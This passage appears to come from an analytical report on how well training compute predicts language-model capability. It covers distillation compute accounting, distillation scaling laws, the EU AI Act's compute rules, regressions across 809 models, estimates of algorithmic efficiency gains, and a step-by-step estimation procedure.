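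By the 6ND rule, Minitron 4B's last training run took 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The run used 22 tokens per parameter, close to Chinchilla's ratio. The corrected loss formula predicts a loss of 2.24, which is worse than its prediction for LLaMA 7B, but Minitron 4B scored 58.6% on MMLU, over 23 points more than LLaMA 7B.

The model is also the efficient end of a trend reported by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They looked for the models from major developers that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, with the least training compute. (They rescale the scores so that guessing counts as 0.) Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6% with 10²³·¹ FLOP, and Minitron 4B later scored 18.0% with 10²¹·⁴, a 50-fold reduction. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute from each model's own parameters and tokens. This is what happens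 to the comparison as more of Minitron's history goes into the account:

| Compute added to the account | Amount (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) | Compared with Flan-UL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron 4B's own training | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 53 times less |
| The teacher's forward passes for Minitron 4B | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 5.3 × 10²¹ | 24 times less |
| Minitron 8B, including the teacher's forward passes | 7.6 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²² | 10 times less |
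| Training Nemotron-4 15B | 7.5 × 10²³ | 7.6 × 10²³ | 6 times more |

The teacher's forward passes alone took more compute than the student's training. A forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter and training takes 6, so this happens whenever the teacher has more than three times as many parameters as the student.

The table still omits some development work. To choose the shapes of the two Minitron models, Nvidia trained 15 designs at the larger size and 18 at the smaller, each on about 1.8 billion tokens. Excluding the teacher's compute, that comes to roughly 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly as much as Minitron 4B's final training run.

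The last row overstates the compute needed to score 18% on MMLU-Pro, because Nemotron-4 15B (66.6% on MMLU) is a better model than Minitron 4B and is useful in its own right. But Minitron 4B's total is still about twice Flan-UL2's even if it includes only a third of the parent's training compute, with the rest assigned to the other two models in the family.

Nvidia also tested directly whether anyone could get similar results from so little compute without the parent. These are scores for models with 4 billion parameters:

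| Starting point | Training | Tokens | MMLU (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | ordinary | 150 billion | 24.4 | 46.2 |
| Random parameters | ordinary | 400 billion | 26.2 | 48.2 |
| Cut from the 15-billion model | ordinary | 150 billion | 24.6 | 50.9 |
| Cut from the 15-billion model | distillation | 100 billion | 37.8 | 51.0 |
| Cut from Minitron 8B | distillation | 100 billion | 42.5 | 52.0 |

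Without distillation, the models scored at about chance on MMLU. Muralidharan and colleagues treat the distilled runs on 100 billion tokens and the ordinary runs on 150 billion as equal in compute. By operation count, the distilled runs took about 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP and the ordinary ones 3.8 × 10²¹, so the comparison somewhat favours distillation. But an ordinary run on 400 billion tokens took 1.0 × 10²² FLOP, far more than either, and scored barely above chance.

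So the 50-fold reduction is real for a developer who has Nemotron-4 15B, but it is weak evidence of how much compute training from scratch requires. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge teachers as a possible cause, listing them among the company-specific advantages they call "secret sauce". In their main estimates, Nvidia and Microsoft each use compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers. Both companies have built small models with the help of larger ones, so some of that apparent efficiency probably comes from compute that was counted toward other models.

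Teacher models can't explain all the measured progress, though. Epoch AI notes that some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find that the compute needed for a given capability falls very quickly.

### When a teacher saves compute overall

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested whether distillation still pays once the teacher is in the account. With the usual approximation for a forward pass, their formula for the total compute is:

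C ≈ 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher, D_S is the number of tokens used for distillation, and D_T is the number used to train the teacher. The three terms are the compute for the student's training, the teacher's forward passes and the teacher's training. A developer who already has the teacher can drop the last term. One who has also stored the teacher's probabilities from an earlier distillation can drop the middle term as well.

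The team at Apple trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss from its size, its number of training tokens and the teacher's loss. In the formula, the teacher's size and training tokens affect the prediction only through the teacher's loss. The team then searched for the least compute needed to reach a given result, with and without a teacher.

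If the developer has to train the teacher and wants only one student, ordinary training always gives a lower loss for the same total compute. If the teacher already exists, or will serve many students or users, distillation can be more efficient. But with enough compute or text, ordinary training catches up, even when the teacher's compute isn't counted. Larger students need more compute or text to reach that point, so they can benefit more from distillation.

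Beyond a certain point, improving the teacher makes the student worse, because the student can no longer imitate it well. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. Because a student's performance doesn't rise steadily with its teacher's compute, it would also be a mistake to estimate the student's capability from the sum of the two models' compute.

The share of compute missing from the student's own figure varies widely. Busbridge and colleagues calculate the best way to divide a total compute budget among training the teacher, running the teacher's forward passes and training the student. For a student with up to about 3 billion parameters and a budget of up to about 10²¹ FLOP, most of the compute should go to training the teacher. For a student with at least 10 billion parameters and a budget of at least 10²⁵ FLOP, each of the three should take about a third, so the student's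 own figure is too low by a factor of only about 3.

These results come from one collection of English web text and measure loss, not test scores. They also don't cover students that inherit parameters. Nvidia's figures lead to a similar conclusion for that case. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that making the 8-billion and 4-billion models from the 15-billion one, instead of training all three from scratch on the same number of tokens, cuts the compute for the whole family by a factor of 1.8. The much larger saving that they advertise, 40 times fewer tokens, applies to each additional model. Had Nvidia wanted only the 4-billion model, training it from scratch on 8 trillion tokens would have taken 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP, about a quarter of what the route through the larger models took. (Nobody has tested whether that model would have been as good.)

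### Marginal and cumulative compute

An analyst can therefore give two defensible figures for the same student. The marginal figure is the compute a developer needs once the teacher exists, and the cumulative figure adds the compute used to create the teacher. For Minitron 4B, the marginal figure is about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP and the cumulative figure is about 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Only the cumulative figure includes the intermediate step of producing Minitron 8B.

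The marginal compute is the right figure for predicting how soon others can copy a capability, but it always assumes a certain kind of access to existing models. A competitor who can only buy text from a closed model can't repeat what Nvidia did, because that requires the parent's parameters. Once a developer releases the student, as Nvidia did by publishing Minitron's parameters, the marginal compute drops to zero because anyone can download the model without training anything.

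The cumulative figure is useful for judging how much compute it took to create the capability in the first place, or how much a developer would need without access to a stronger model. It is closer to an upper limit than to a minimum, because the developer may have used a better teacher than necessary. For example, Nvidia's older Nemotron-3 8B scored 54.7% on MMLU after ordinary training with 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. It scored 4 points lower than Minitron 4B but used a quarter of that model's cumulative compute. Cumulative figures for related models also can't be added together, since each includes the compute of the same parent.

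Marginal figures are a poor guide to the compute needed for the next frontier model, which usually has no stronger model to learn from. A student can surpass its teacher. Some of Busbridge and colleagues' students ended with a lower loss than their teachers, and phi-4 beat GPT-4o on two tests. But a 50-fold reduction in compute from copying an existing ability is no reason to expect the same reduction when developing a new one.

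For models trained on synthetic text, the cumulative training compute is often unknown, because the teacher's developer hasn't published the teacher's share. The compute used to write the text is easier to bound. To write phi-4's 400 billion synthetic tokens, a teacher with 200 billion active parameters, a size chosen only for illustration, would need 2 × (200 × 10⁹) × (400 × 10⁹) = 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth of phi-4's own training compute. Discarding half of the output, or revising every passage once, would roughly double the teacher's FLOP.

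### How the EU's rules count teachers

The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP have "high-impact capabilities". Its measure of compute falls between a purely marginal and a purely cumulative figure. Under Recital 111, a model's cumulative compute covers everything the developer does before release to make the model more capable. That includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic text as well as pre-training.

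In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) explains how it applies this. As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, but there are exceptions:

| Compute spent on | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic text that isn't public, including discarded samples | yes |
| Generating synthetic text that is public | no |
| Training a model whose parameters go into the new one | yes |
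| Training a parent model used for distillation | no |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | no |
| Evaluations, and experiments whose results the developer discards | no |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | no |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, for example, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission exempts public synthetic text because developers may not be able to tell it from other public text. The list doesn't mention a teacher's forward passes during distillation, but the general rule seems to cover them.

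How a student is made can therefore change its official figure more than a hundredfold. Minitron 4B contains parameters from Nemotron-4 15B, so on a plain reading the parent's training counts and the total is about 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP. A student of the same size that started from random parameters and learned from the same teacher's probabilities on 94 billion tokens would total about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Both are far below the threshold, but the same difference would matter for students of the largest models.

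The rules are less clear when a company distils its own model. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make models hard to separate. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that smaller variants keep the larger model's status as a general-purpose model because the original model's compute counts too. This is hard to reconcile with the exemption for parent models, which applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so a provider could argue for either reading.

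Different rules apply when another company modifies a model. The Act places models with high-impact capabilities in a systemic-risk class. If the company changes one of these models enough to become the provider of the new version, the Commission presumes that the new version also has high-impact capabilities. The company then takes on the obligations for that class, even if its own training run used far less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

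The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. That month, the guidelines' web page still listed the 2025 documents.

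## How much of the difference between models compute explains

Individual cases show that the training text, teacher models and the split between parameters and tokens can each matter a lot, but they don't show how much these factors matter across models in general. To estimate this, Mertens and colleagues compared the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with each model's training compute, release date and developer.

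### A regression on 809 models

Most of the scores come from a public leaderboard of open models that the company Hugging Face ran until March 2025. Mertens and colleagues rescaled them so that guessing counts as 0, and then fitted:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀ C + period + developer + model

Here y is the rescaled score and C is the training compute in FLOP. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at 50%, 0.85 at 70% and 2.2 at 90%. Taking log-odds turns the S-shaped curve of scores against compute into a straight line.

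The period term has one value for each of three release periods, which last nine to twelve months each, so it captures progress that the whole field shares. The developer term has one value for each of ten major developers and each of three groups of smaller ones. The model term is whatever the other terms don't explain.

The coefficient of 0.789 means that ten times more compute raises the log-odds by that amount. That takes a model from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%.

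To divide up the variation in scores, Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition. It adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit:

| Sample | Compute | Developer and release period | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 32% | 21% | 47% |
| 122 models from the ten major developers | 45% | 19% | 36% |

In the full sample, compute explains only about a third of the variation, partly because the leaderboard contains many fine-tuned versions of the same model. Mertens and colleagues count 211 base models that account for 770 of its entries. Versions of one base model have nearly the same training compute, so almost all the differences among them must come from something else. The share for the major developers is probably the better guide to a new model from a well-known company.

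### Turning a coefficient into a compute factor

The regression also measures how efficiently each developer uses compute. If a developer's models score higher than their compute and release period predict, one can ask how much extra compute would have raised the score by the same amount. Since a tenfold increase adds 0.789, an effect of size e is worth a factor of:

M = 10^(e/0.789)

Microsoft's effect is 1.407, and 1.407/0.789 is 1.78, so M is 10^1.78, or about 60. Mertens and colleagues give 60.5, using unrounded numbers. These are the results for all ten developers, relative to a group of small developers:

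| Developer | Effect (log-odds) | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 60.5 |
| 01-AI | 1.07 | 0.16 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3 |

For xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, the standard error is almost as large as the effect, so the data don't show that these companies use compute better than small developers. Nvidia and Microsoft are clearly ahead, though teacher models probably account for part of their lead.

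The factors are also sensitive to the coefficient, because it appears in an exponent. The coefficient's standard error is 0.192. If Microsoft's effect stayed the same, its factor would be about 230 if the true coefficient were one standard error lower and 27 if it were one standard error higher.

The coefficient also changes with the size of the models. Mertens and colleagues split the 122 models from major developers at the median compute and fitted each half separately. The coefficient was 1.10 for the smaller models and 0.47 for the larger ones. The fitted effects imply that Microsoft used compute about 20 times as efficiently as DeepSeek among the smaller models and 1.3 times as efficiently among the larger ones. Each half has only 61 models, so neither ratio is precise, but they differ enough that Microsoft's factor of 60.5 is unsuitable for large models.

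DeepSeek's low factor may also partly reflect how Mertens and colleagues counted compute, since overstating a developer's compute makes it look inefficient. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, 6ND gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Mertens and colleagues use 10^25.8, or about 6 × 10²⁵, which is about what 6ND gives with all the parameters and is 18 times too high.

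Because of shared progress, a developer in the first period, which ended in September 2023, would have needed an estimated 7.5 times as much compute to match the score of a typical model from the last period, which began in July 2024. That is a gain of roughly 3 to 4 times a year, but all of it came between the first and second periods. The fitted effect is 0.702 for the second period and 0.692 for the third, so the regression shows no shared progress after mid-2024.

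The model term varies even more than most of the developer effects. Among models from the ten major developers, one at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. The regression controls for developer and period, so this is the spread between models that the same company might release at about the same time. For two models with equal compute, a 41-fold difference in efficiency corresponds to scores of roughly 35% and 65%.

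Errors in the compute figures end up in the model term and account for some of that spread. But a gap of this kind is possible even with the best-documented figures. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems that Mertens and colleagues used as a check, the 90th percentile was 186 times the 10th. They suggest that some developers aimed specifically at mathematics.

### A third of the variation, but most of the frontier's progress

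Mertens and colleagues also conclude that compute is the main cause of progress at the frontier. This is compatible with compute explaining only a third of the variation among all the models in their sample, because the frontier result compares only the best model at the start of the period with the best at the end. By their figures, the later model used about 5,000 times as much compute.

A factor of 5,000 in compute is 3.7 tenfold increases, which add 3.7 × 0.789 = 2.9 to the log-odds. Shared progress, at a factor of 7.5, adds only 0.7. But if two models have the same compute, the developer, the date and the individual model account for all of the difference between them.

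Mertens and colleagues break down the improvement at the frontier in this way, once with all their data and once without the closed models whose compute is a guess:

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | −0.7 |
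| Change implied by the scores | +2.5 | +1.8 |

Llama 2 70B scored 30.2%, DeepSeek V3 73.2% and GPT-4.5 84.6%. By this account, compute explains more than the whole rise from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for an OpenAI model of its size. (The parts in the last column add up to 1.2 instead of 1.8, and the published total is 2.5, so that column contains an error.)

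Mertens and colleagues also put compute's share of the top score at 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These percentages depend on the amount of compute chosen as the starting point. The published coefficients reproduce both if the starting point is about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a tiny training run, but would give 52% and 81% if it were 10²² FLOP. The changes in the table are more informative because they don't depend on the starting point.

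### Doubts about the frontier result

OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute. The figure of 10^27.6 FLOP comes from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that estimates the details of closed models. That figure is eight times the estimate for Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 used only as much compute as Grok 4, frontier compute grew about 600-fold instead of 5,000-fold. Compute would still add 2.2 to the log-odds, far more than anything else in the table.

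Compute explains less of the difference in the comparison that avoids guesses. If DeepSeek V3's compute is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it had about four times as much as Llama 2 70B. At the same coefficient, that adds 0.5 to the log-odds, about a quarter of the rise in the score. Most of DeepSeek V3's improvement would then come from better methods, data and post-training.

The starting point is also too low. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, within the first period. It was much stronger than Llama 2 70B and almost certainly took far more compute to train. A comparison starting with GPT-4 would show less growth in compute and a smaller rise in the score.

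Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because their data don't include the compute these models use while answering. With those models included, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. Their data end in March 2025, and developers have relied much more on reasoning since then. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that frontier developers got most of their gains up to GPT-4.5 from larger training runs, but weak evidence about later models.

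### How fast efficiency improves each year

Several groups have estimated how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a version of DeepMind's loss formula to published models, with terms that make parameters and tokens more effective each year. They note that their estimate includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms.

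*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses test scores instead. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly. To compare models across years, the paper assigns each of 179 models a capability and each of 38 benchmarks a difficulty, on the same scale. A model's predicted score on a benchmark is 50% when the two are equal, and rises along an S-shaped curve as capability exceeds difficulty. The paper then examines how the compute needed to reach a given capability changed over time.

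A single capability number doesn't show what a model is especially good or bad at. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

Epoch AI collects these estimates with two others, one by Aaron Scher and one by Parker Whitfill and two colleagues. Anson Ho, who worked on both of the studies above, adds his own guess. The numbers are the factor by which the required compute falls each year:

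| Estimate | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | 16 | 2 to 200 (around his own guess of 20) |
| Anson Ho's guess, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are very wide. Over three years, 2 times a year compounds to a factor of 8, and 50 times a year to 125,000. The central values also depend on the method. Two other calculations in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gave 10 and 20 times a year.

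One reason is that few models have both a reliable compute figure and comparable scores. A common method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. With only a handful of points, the line can be implausibly steep. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute, according to Epoch AI. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or over 200 million.

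### Whitfill's objection

More data would not solve every problem with these estimates. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* assumes all developers in a given year are equally efficient. But some have better methods than others, and developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work.

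This can bias the result in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the benefit of their methods to the data and underestimates progress. If developers with much better methods usually lead the market with a modest amount of data, the fit overestimates progress.

Whitfill finds some evidence that the estimate is too high. The estimated rate of progress is a coefficient for time divided by the exponent on training tokens. That exponent is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the methods fixed, as in Epoch AI's corrected version of DeepMind's formula, but *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* estimates it at about 0.04. If 0.37 is correct, the estimated rate is about nine times too high. Because the rate is the logarithm of the yearly improvement factor, a ninefold correction would reduce an improvement of 3 times a year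 to 1.13 times.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the studies could differ for many other reasons. He also ran simulations with a true rate of 45% a year and a moderate correlation between the quality of a developer's methods and the size of its dataset. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation was positive and 93% when it was negative. Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to his own estimate, but still thinks that progress of several times a year is likely, because different methods support it.

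Mertens and colleagues avoid part of this problem because the developer terms in their regression account for lasting differences between companies. But if a company saves its largest training runs for its best recipes, the compute coefficient of 0.789 would include some of the benefit of those recipes and would be too high.

### Better data or better algorithms

Mertens and colleagues conclude from their regression that scale drives performance at the frontier, and that no company is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute. In their account, shared progress and companies' own techniques matter most for making smaller, cheaper models.

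Ho thinks better data accounts for most of the progress that compute doesn't explain. DeepSeek V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency grew 10 times a year, DeepSeek V3 should use compute about a million times as efficiently, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. The training data changed far more, from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks that developers care about. Developers also spend heavily on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion.

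Both readings can be right, since one is about total progress and the other is about the part that compute doesn't explain. But they differ on how large that part is. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. Efficiency contributes more than this growth in compute if it improves by a factor of 10 a year, but slightly less if it improves by a factor of 3 to 4, the rate implied by Mertens and colleagues' shared progress.

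To test the role of data, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, took one public recipe for building and training a model and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and carefully filtered. They trained small models using combinations of recipe and collection, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests.

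At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and the newer recipe a gain of 3.7. Together they gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44 (12.0 × 3.7), so they seem to overlap. Patel and Han nevertheless describe them as mostly independent, because adding separate effects for the recipe and the text explains 88% of the variance in scores.

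This is the most direct evidence that data mattered more than algorithms, but it comes from very small training runs. Gopher took about 50,000 times as much compute as the largest of them. Patel and Han warn that large models may benefit less from careful data filtering, and that much research on model design makes large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments can't measure.

The result also depends on the tests. Models trained on the Pile, a later collection that includes academic papers, code and legal opinions, scored lower than models trained on OpenWebText, probably because the tests are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

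Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from data much lower, at no more than a factor of 3. They call this estimate highly uncertain and leave it out of their main totals. It rests on the experiments in *DataComp-LM*, where most of the older web collections were within a factor of 3 of each other. They note that the developers of DCLM-Baseline claim a factor of 10 for their own dataset. They also say newer collections such as UltraFineWeb could have a larger effect.

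Gundlach and colleagues' estimate covers progress up to 2023, while Patel and Han's uses text from as late as 2025. So it is quite possible that data contributed a factor of about 3 up to 2023 and considerably more since. Neither estimate includes synthetic text, which Ho considers the strongest part of the case for data.

### Gains that depend on the amount of compute

Gundlach and colleagues offer another reason why efficiency seems to improve so quickly. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* implies a total gain of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues measured the main changes in small models, they found a combined gain of only 7.9 over the LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before the Transformer, today's standard design. (Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so adding up individual improvements also overstates the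 total.)

They attribute most of the rest to how the two designs scale. In their experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from about 8 times at an easily reached loss to 29 times at a lower one. Extrapolating this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gives a factor of 352 for the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers. Including the better split between parameters and tokens and some smaller changes brings the total to 3,360.

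That extension is very long, because the study's Transformers had at most 29 million parameters. If the difference between the two scaling exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed.

If they are right, a single efficiency factor for all models is a mistake. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with two simple formulas, where A stands for the quality of the algorithms:

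capability = A × compute

capability = min(A, compute) × compute

In the first formula, doubling A always doubles capability. In the second, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them, so a small training run gains nothing from further improvements. The paper presents Gundlach and colleagues' evidence against the first formula as conclusive. Ho is more cautious because the evidence comes from one study with a long extrapolation.

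Mertens and colleagues looked for a similar effect in their own data by letting the coefficient on compute vary by period. It rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, as one would expect if newer methods worked better with more compute. But the standard error of the change was 0.19, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

### Practice for the test

Newer models may also look more efficient because their developers prepared them for the tests. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from contamination. Training a model on many multiple-choice questions is legitimate and doesn't leak any test answers, but it gives the model an advantage on MMLU over an older model that rarely saw questions in that form.

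Newer models scored higher on MMLU than older models with the same pre-training compute. To remove any advantage from earlier practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same practice data before testing it. Old and new models then followed the same scaling law, so the newer models no longer scored higher at equal compute.

Practice also changed how scores grow with compute. Some abilities seem absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones, a pattern researchers call emergence. After the adjustment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that most of these jumps disappeared, and MMLU scores began to rise in much smaller models.

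This is a serious problem for estimates of efficiency that rely on MMLU or similar exams. Part of what looks like better use of compute may be familiarity with the questions, which an older model can acquire through a little fine-tuning. The same could be true of the period and developer effects in Mertens and colleagues' regression, because MMLU-Pro is also a multiple-choice exam and they didn't give all the models the same practice first. Newer models may still be better in general. Practice on exam questions brings out knowledge that a model already has, and exam scores after that practice don't measure other abilities, such as skill at long programming tasks.

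### Two pairs of OpenAI models

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 and gpt-oss-20b in 2025 with about the same amount of compute, but gpt-oss-20b scored higher on MMLU. To estimate the gain in efficiency, Epoch AI looked at how MMLU scores rise with pre-training compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. It concluded that efficiency improved by 2 to 5 times a year, or 32 to 3,125 times over five years.

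GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause of their different results. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, while gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model with extensive post-training that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its training may also have involved help from stronger models and more exam questions.

On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap equal to about a year of frontier progress. GPT-5 may have used less training compute than GPT-4.5, since Epoch AI estimates GPT-5's compute at roughly 10²⁶ FLOP by comparing it with Grok 4. But OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model, and GPT-5 also gains from reasoning before it answers.

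## Estimating capability from a compute figure, step by step

The developer of a model like GPT-5 publishes neither its size nor its training text, so any compute figure is a guess, and refining it is mostly wasted effort. When the parameter and token counts are public, the checks described so far can be combined into one procedure.

### The procedure

1. Find N, D and the source of each. Analysts worked out some published compute figures backwards from benchmark scores, and predicting scores from such a figure is circular. Be suspicious of any figure that comes with neither N and D nor a description of the hardware.

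2. Calculate 6ND. For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of active parameters. People often use the total instead, which makes the model look ten or twenty times less efficient than others of its date. DeepSeek V3 looks like that in the data of Mertens and colleagues.

3. Divide D by N. If the result is between about 10 and 40, leave the compute figure alone. Otherwise, use the corrected loss formula from *Chinchilla Scaling* to find how much compute a well-split model would need for the same predicted loss. It is easy to correct twice here. Recent small models nearly all have very long training runs, so their scores already include the penalty. When you compare a model with its contemporaries, correct only for the difference between its split and theirs. If your estimate puts a 2025 model below the models of 2022, you have probably corrected twice.

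4. Compare the model with others from the same year and, if possible, the same developer. A curve that fits the models of 2022 will underestimate later ones, and you can tell that it is out of date if several models from one year all lie above it. To adjust for a difference in date, you can use the factor of 6 a year from Ho and colleagues, though it is very uncertain.

5. Ask who wrote or selected the text, and whether a teacher took part. In *Ministral 3* (2026), a model with 24 billion parameters scores 81.0% on MMLU, and three smaller models that its developer, Mistral, made by pruning it score 79.4%, 76.1% and 70.7%. Anyone who applied 6ND to the small models' own training would credit that run with abilities that came from the parent. A much larger model in the same family is a reason to check. So is a model that does far better on exams than on recalling facts.

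6. Choose the ability you want to predict. MMLU often stands in for capability in general, and it flatters small models. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists scores for OpenAI's o3 and for the July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small model from Alibaba. The Qwen model is 4 points behind o3 on MMLU (87.2% to 91.6%), 21 points behind on TriviaQA and 27 points behind on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. If a model's distance from its rivals changes that much between tests, one exam score can't represent it.

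7. State a range. Formulas give answers to several decimal places, and it is tempting to report one of them. An estimate without an interval has almost certainly left out the differences between individual models, which are the largest source of error.

### A formula for the last steps

The regression of Mertens and colleagues can supply both a central estimate and a range for MMLU-Pro. With their published constant, it is:

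log-odds = −21.10 + 0.789 × log₁₀ C + period + developer

The period term is 0 for models released before October 2023 and 0.69 for those released between July 2024 and March 2025. The developer terms are the effects listed in the previous section. The score corrected for guessing is y = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the log-odds. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so the uncorrected score is about 10% + 0.9y.

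The range comes from the 41-fold spread in efficiency between models at the 10th and 90th percentiles. If the spread is symmetrical, efficiency varies by a factor of √41, or 6.4, in each direction. In log-odds, that factor is 0.789 × log₁₀ 6.4 = 0.64. Adding and subtracting 0.64 should cover about 80% of the models from major developers, provided that the compute figure is right and the model resembles those in the data. Reasoning models don't meet the second condition, because Mertens and colleagues left them out of the data.

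### Six models with nearly the same compute

All the models below took between 5 × 10²³ and 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The two compute columns are in units of 10²³ FLOP, and "well-split" is the compute from step 3.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | 6ND | Well-split | MMLU (%) | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 | 2.5 | 60.0 | base |
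| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 | 5.9 | 67.6 | base |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 | 8.3 | 68.9 | base |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 | 1.3 | 66.2 | base |
| phi-4 | December 2024 | 14 billion | 9.8 trillion | 8.2 | 2.7 | 84.8 | instruction-tuned |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | July 2025 | 3 billion active, 30 billion in total | 36 trillion | 6.5 | – | 87.2 | instruction-tuned |

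The token count for Qwen3-30B-A3B is the figure *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) gives for Qwen3-32B, on the assumption that Alibaba used the same text for both. The loss formula describes dense models, so it doesn't give a meaningful result for a mixture of experts like Qwen3-30B-A3B. Entering the model's 3 billion active parameters gives a well-split equivalent of 0.3, and entering its 30 billion total parameters gives 15.

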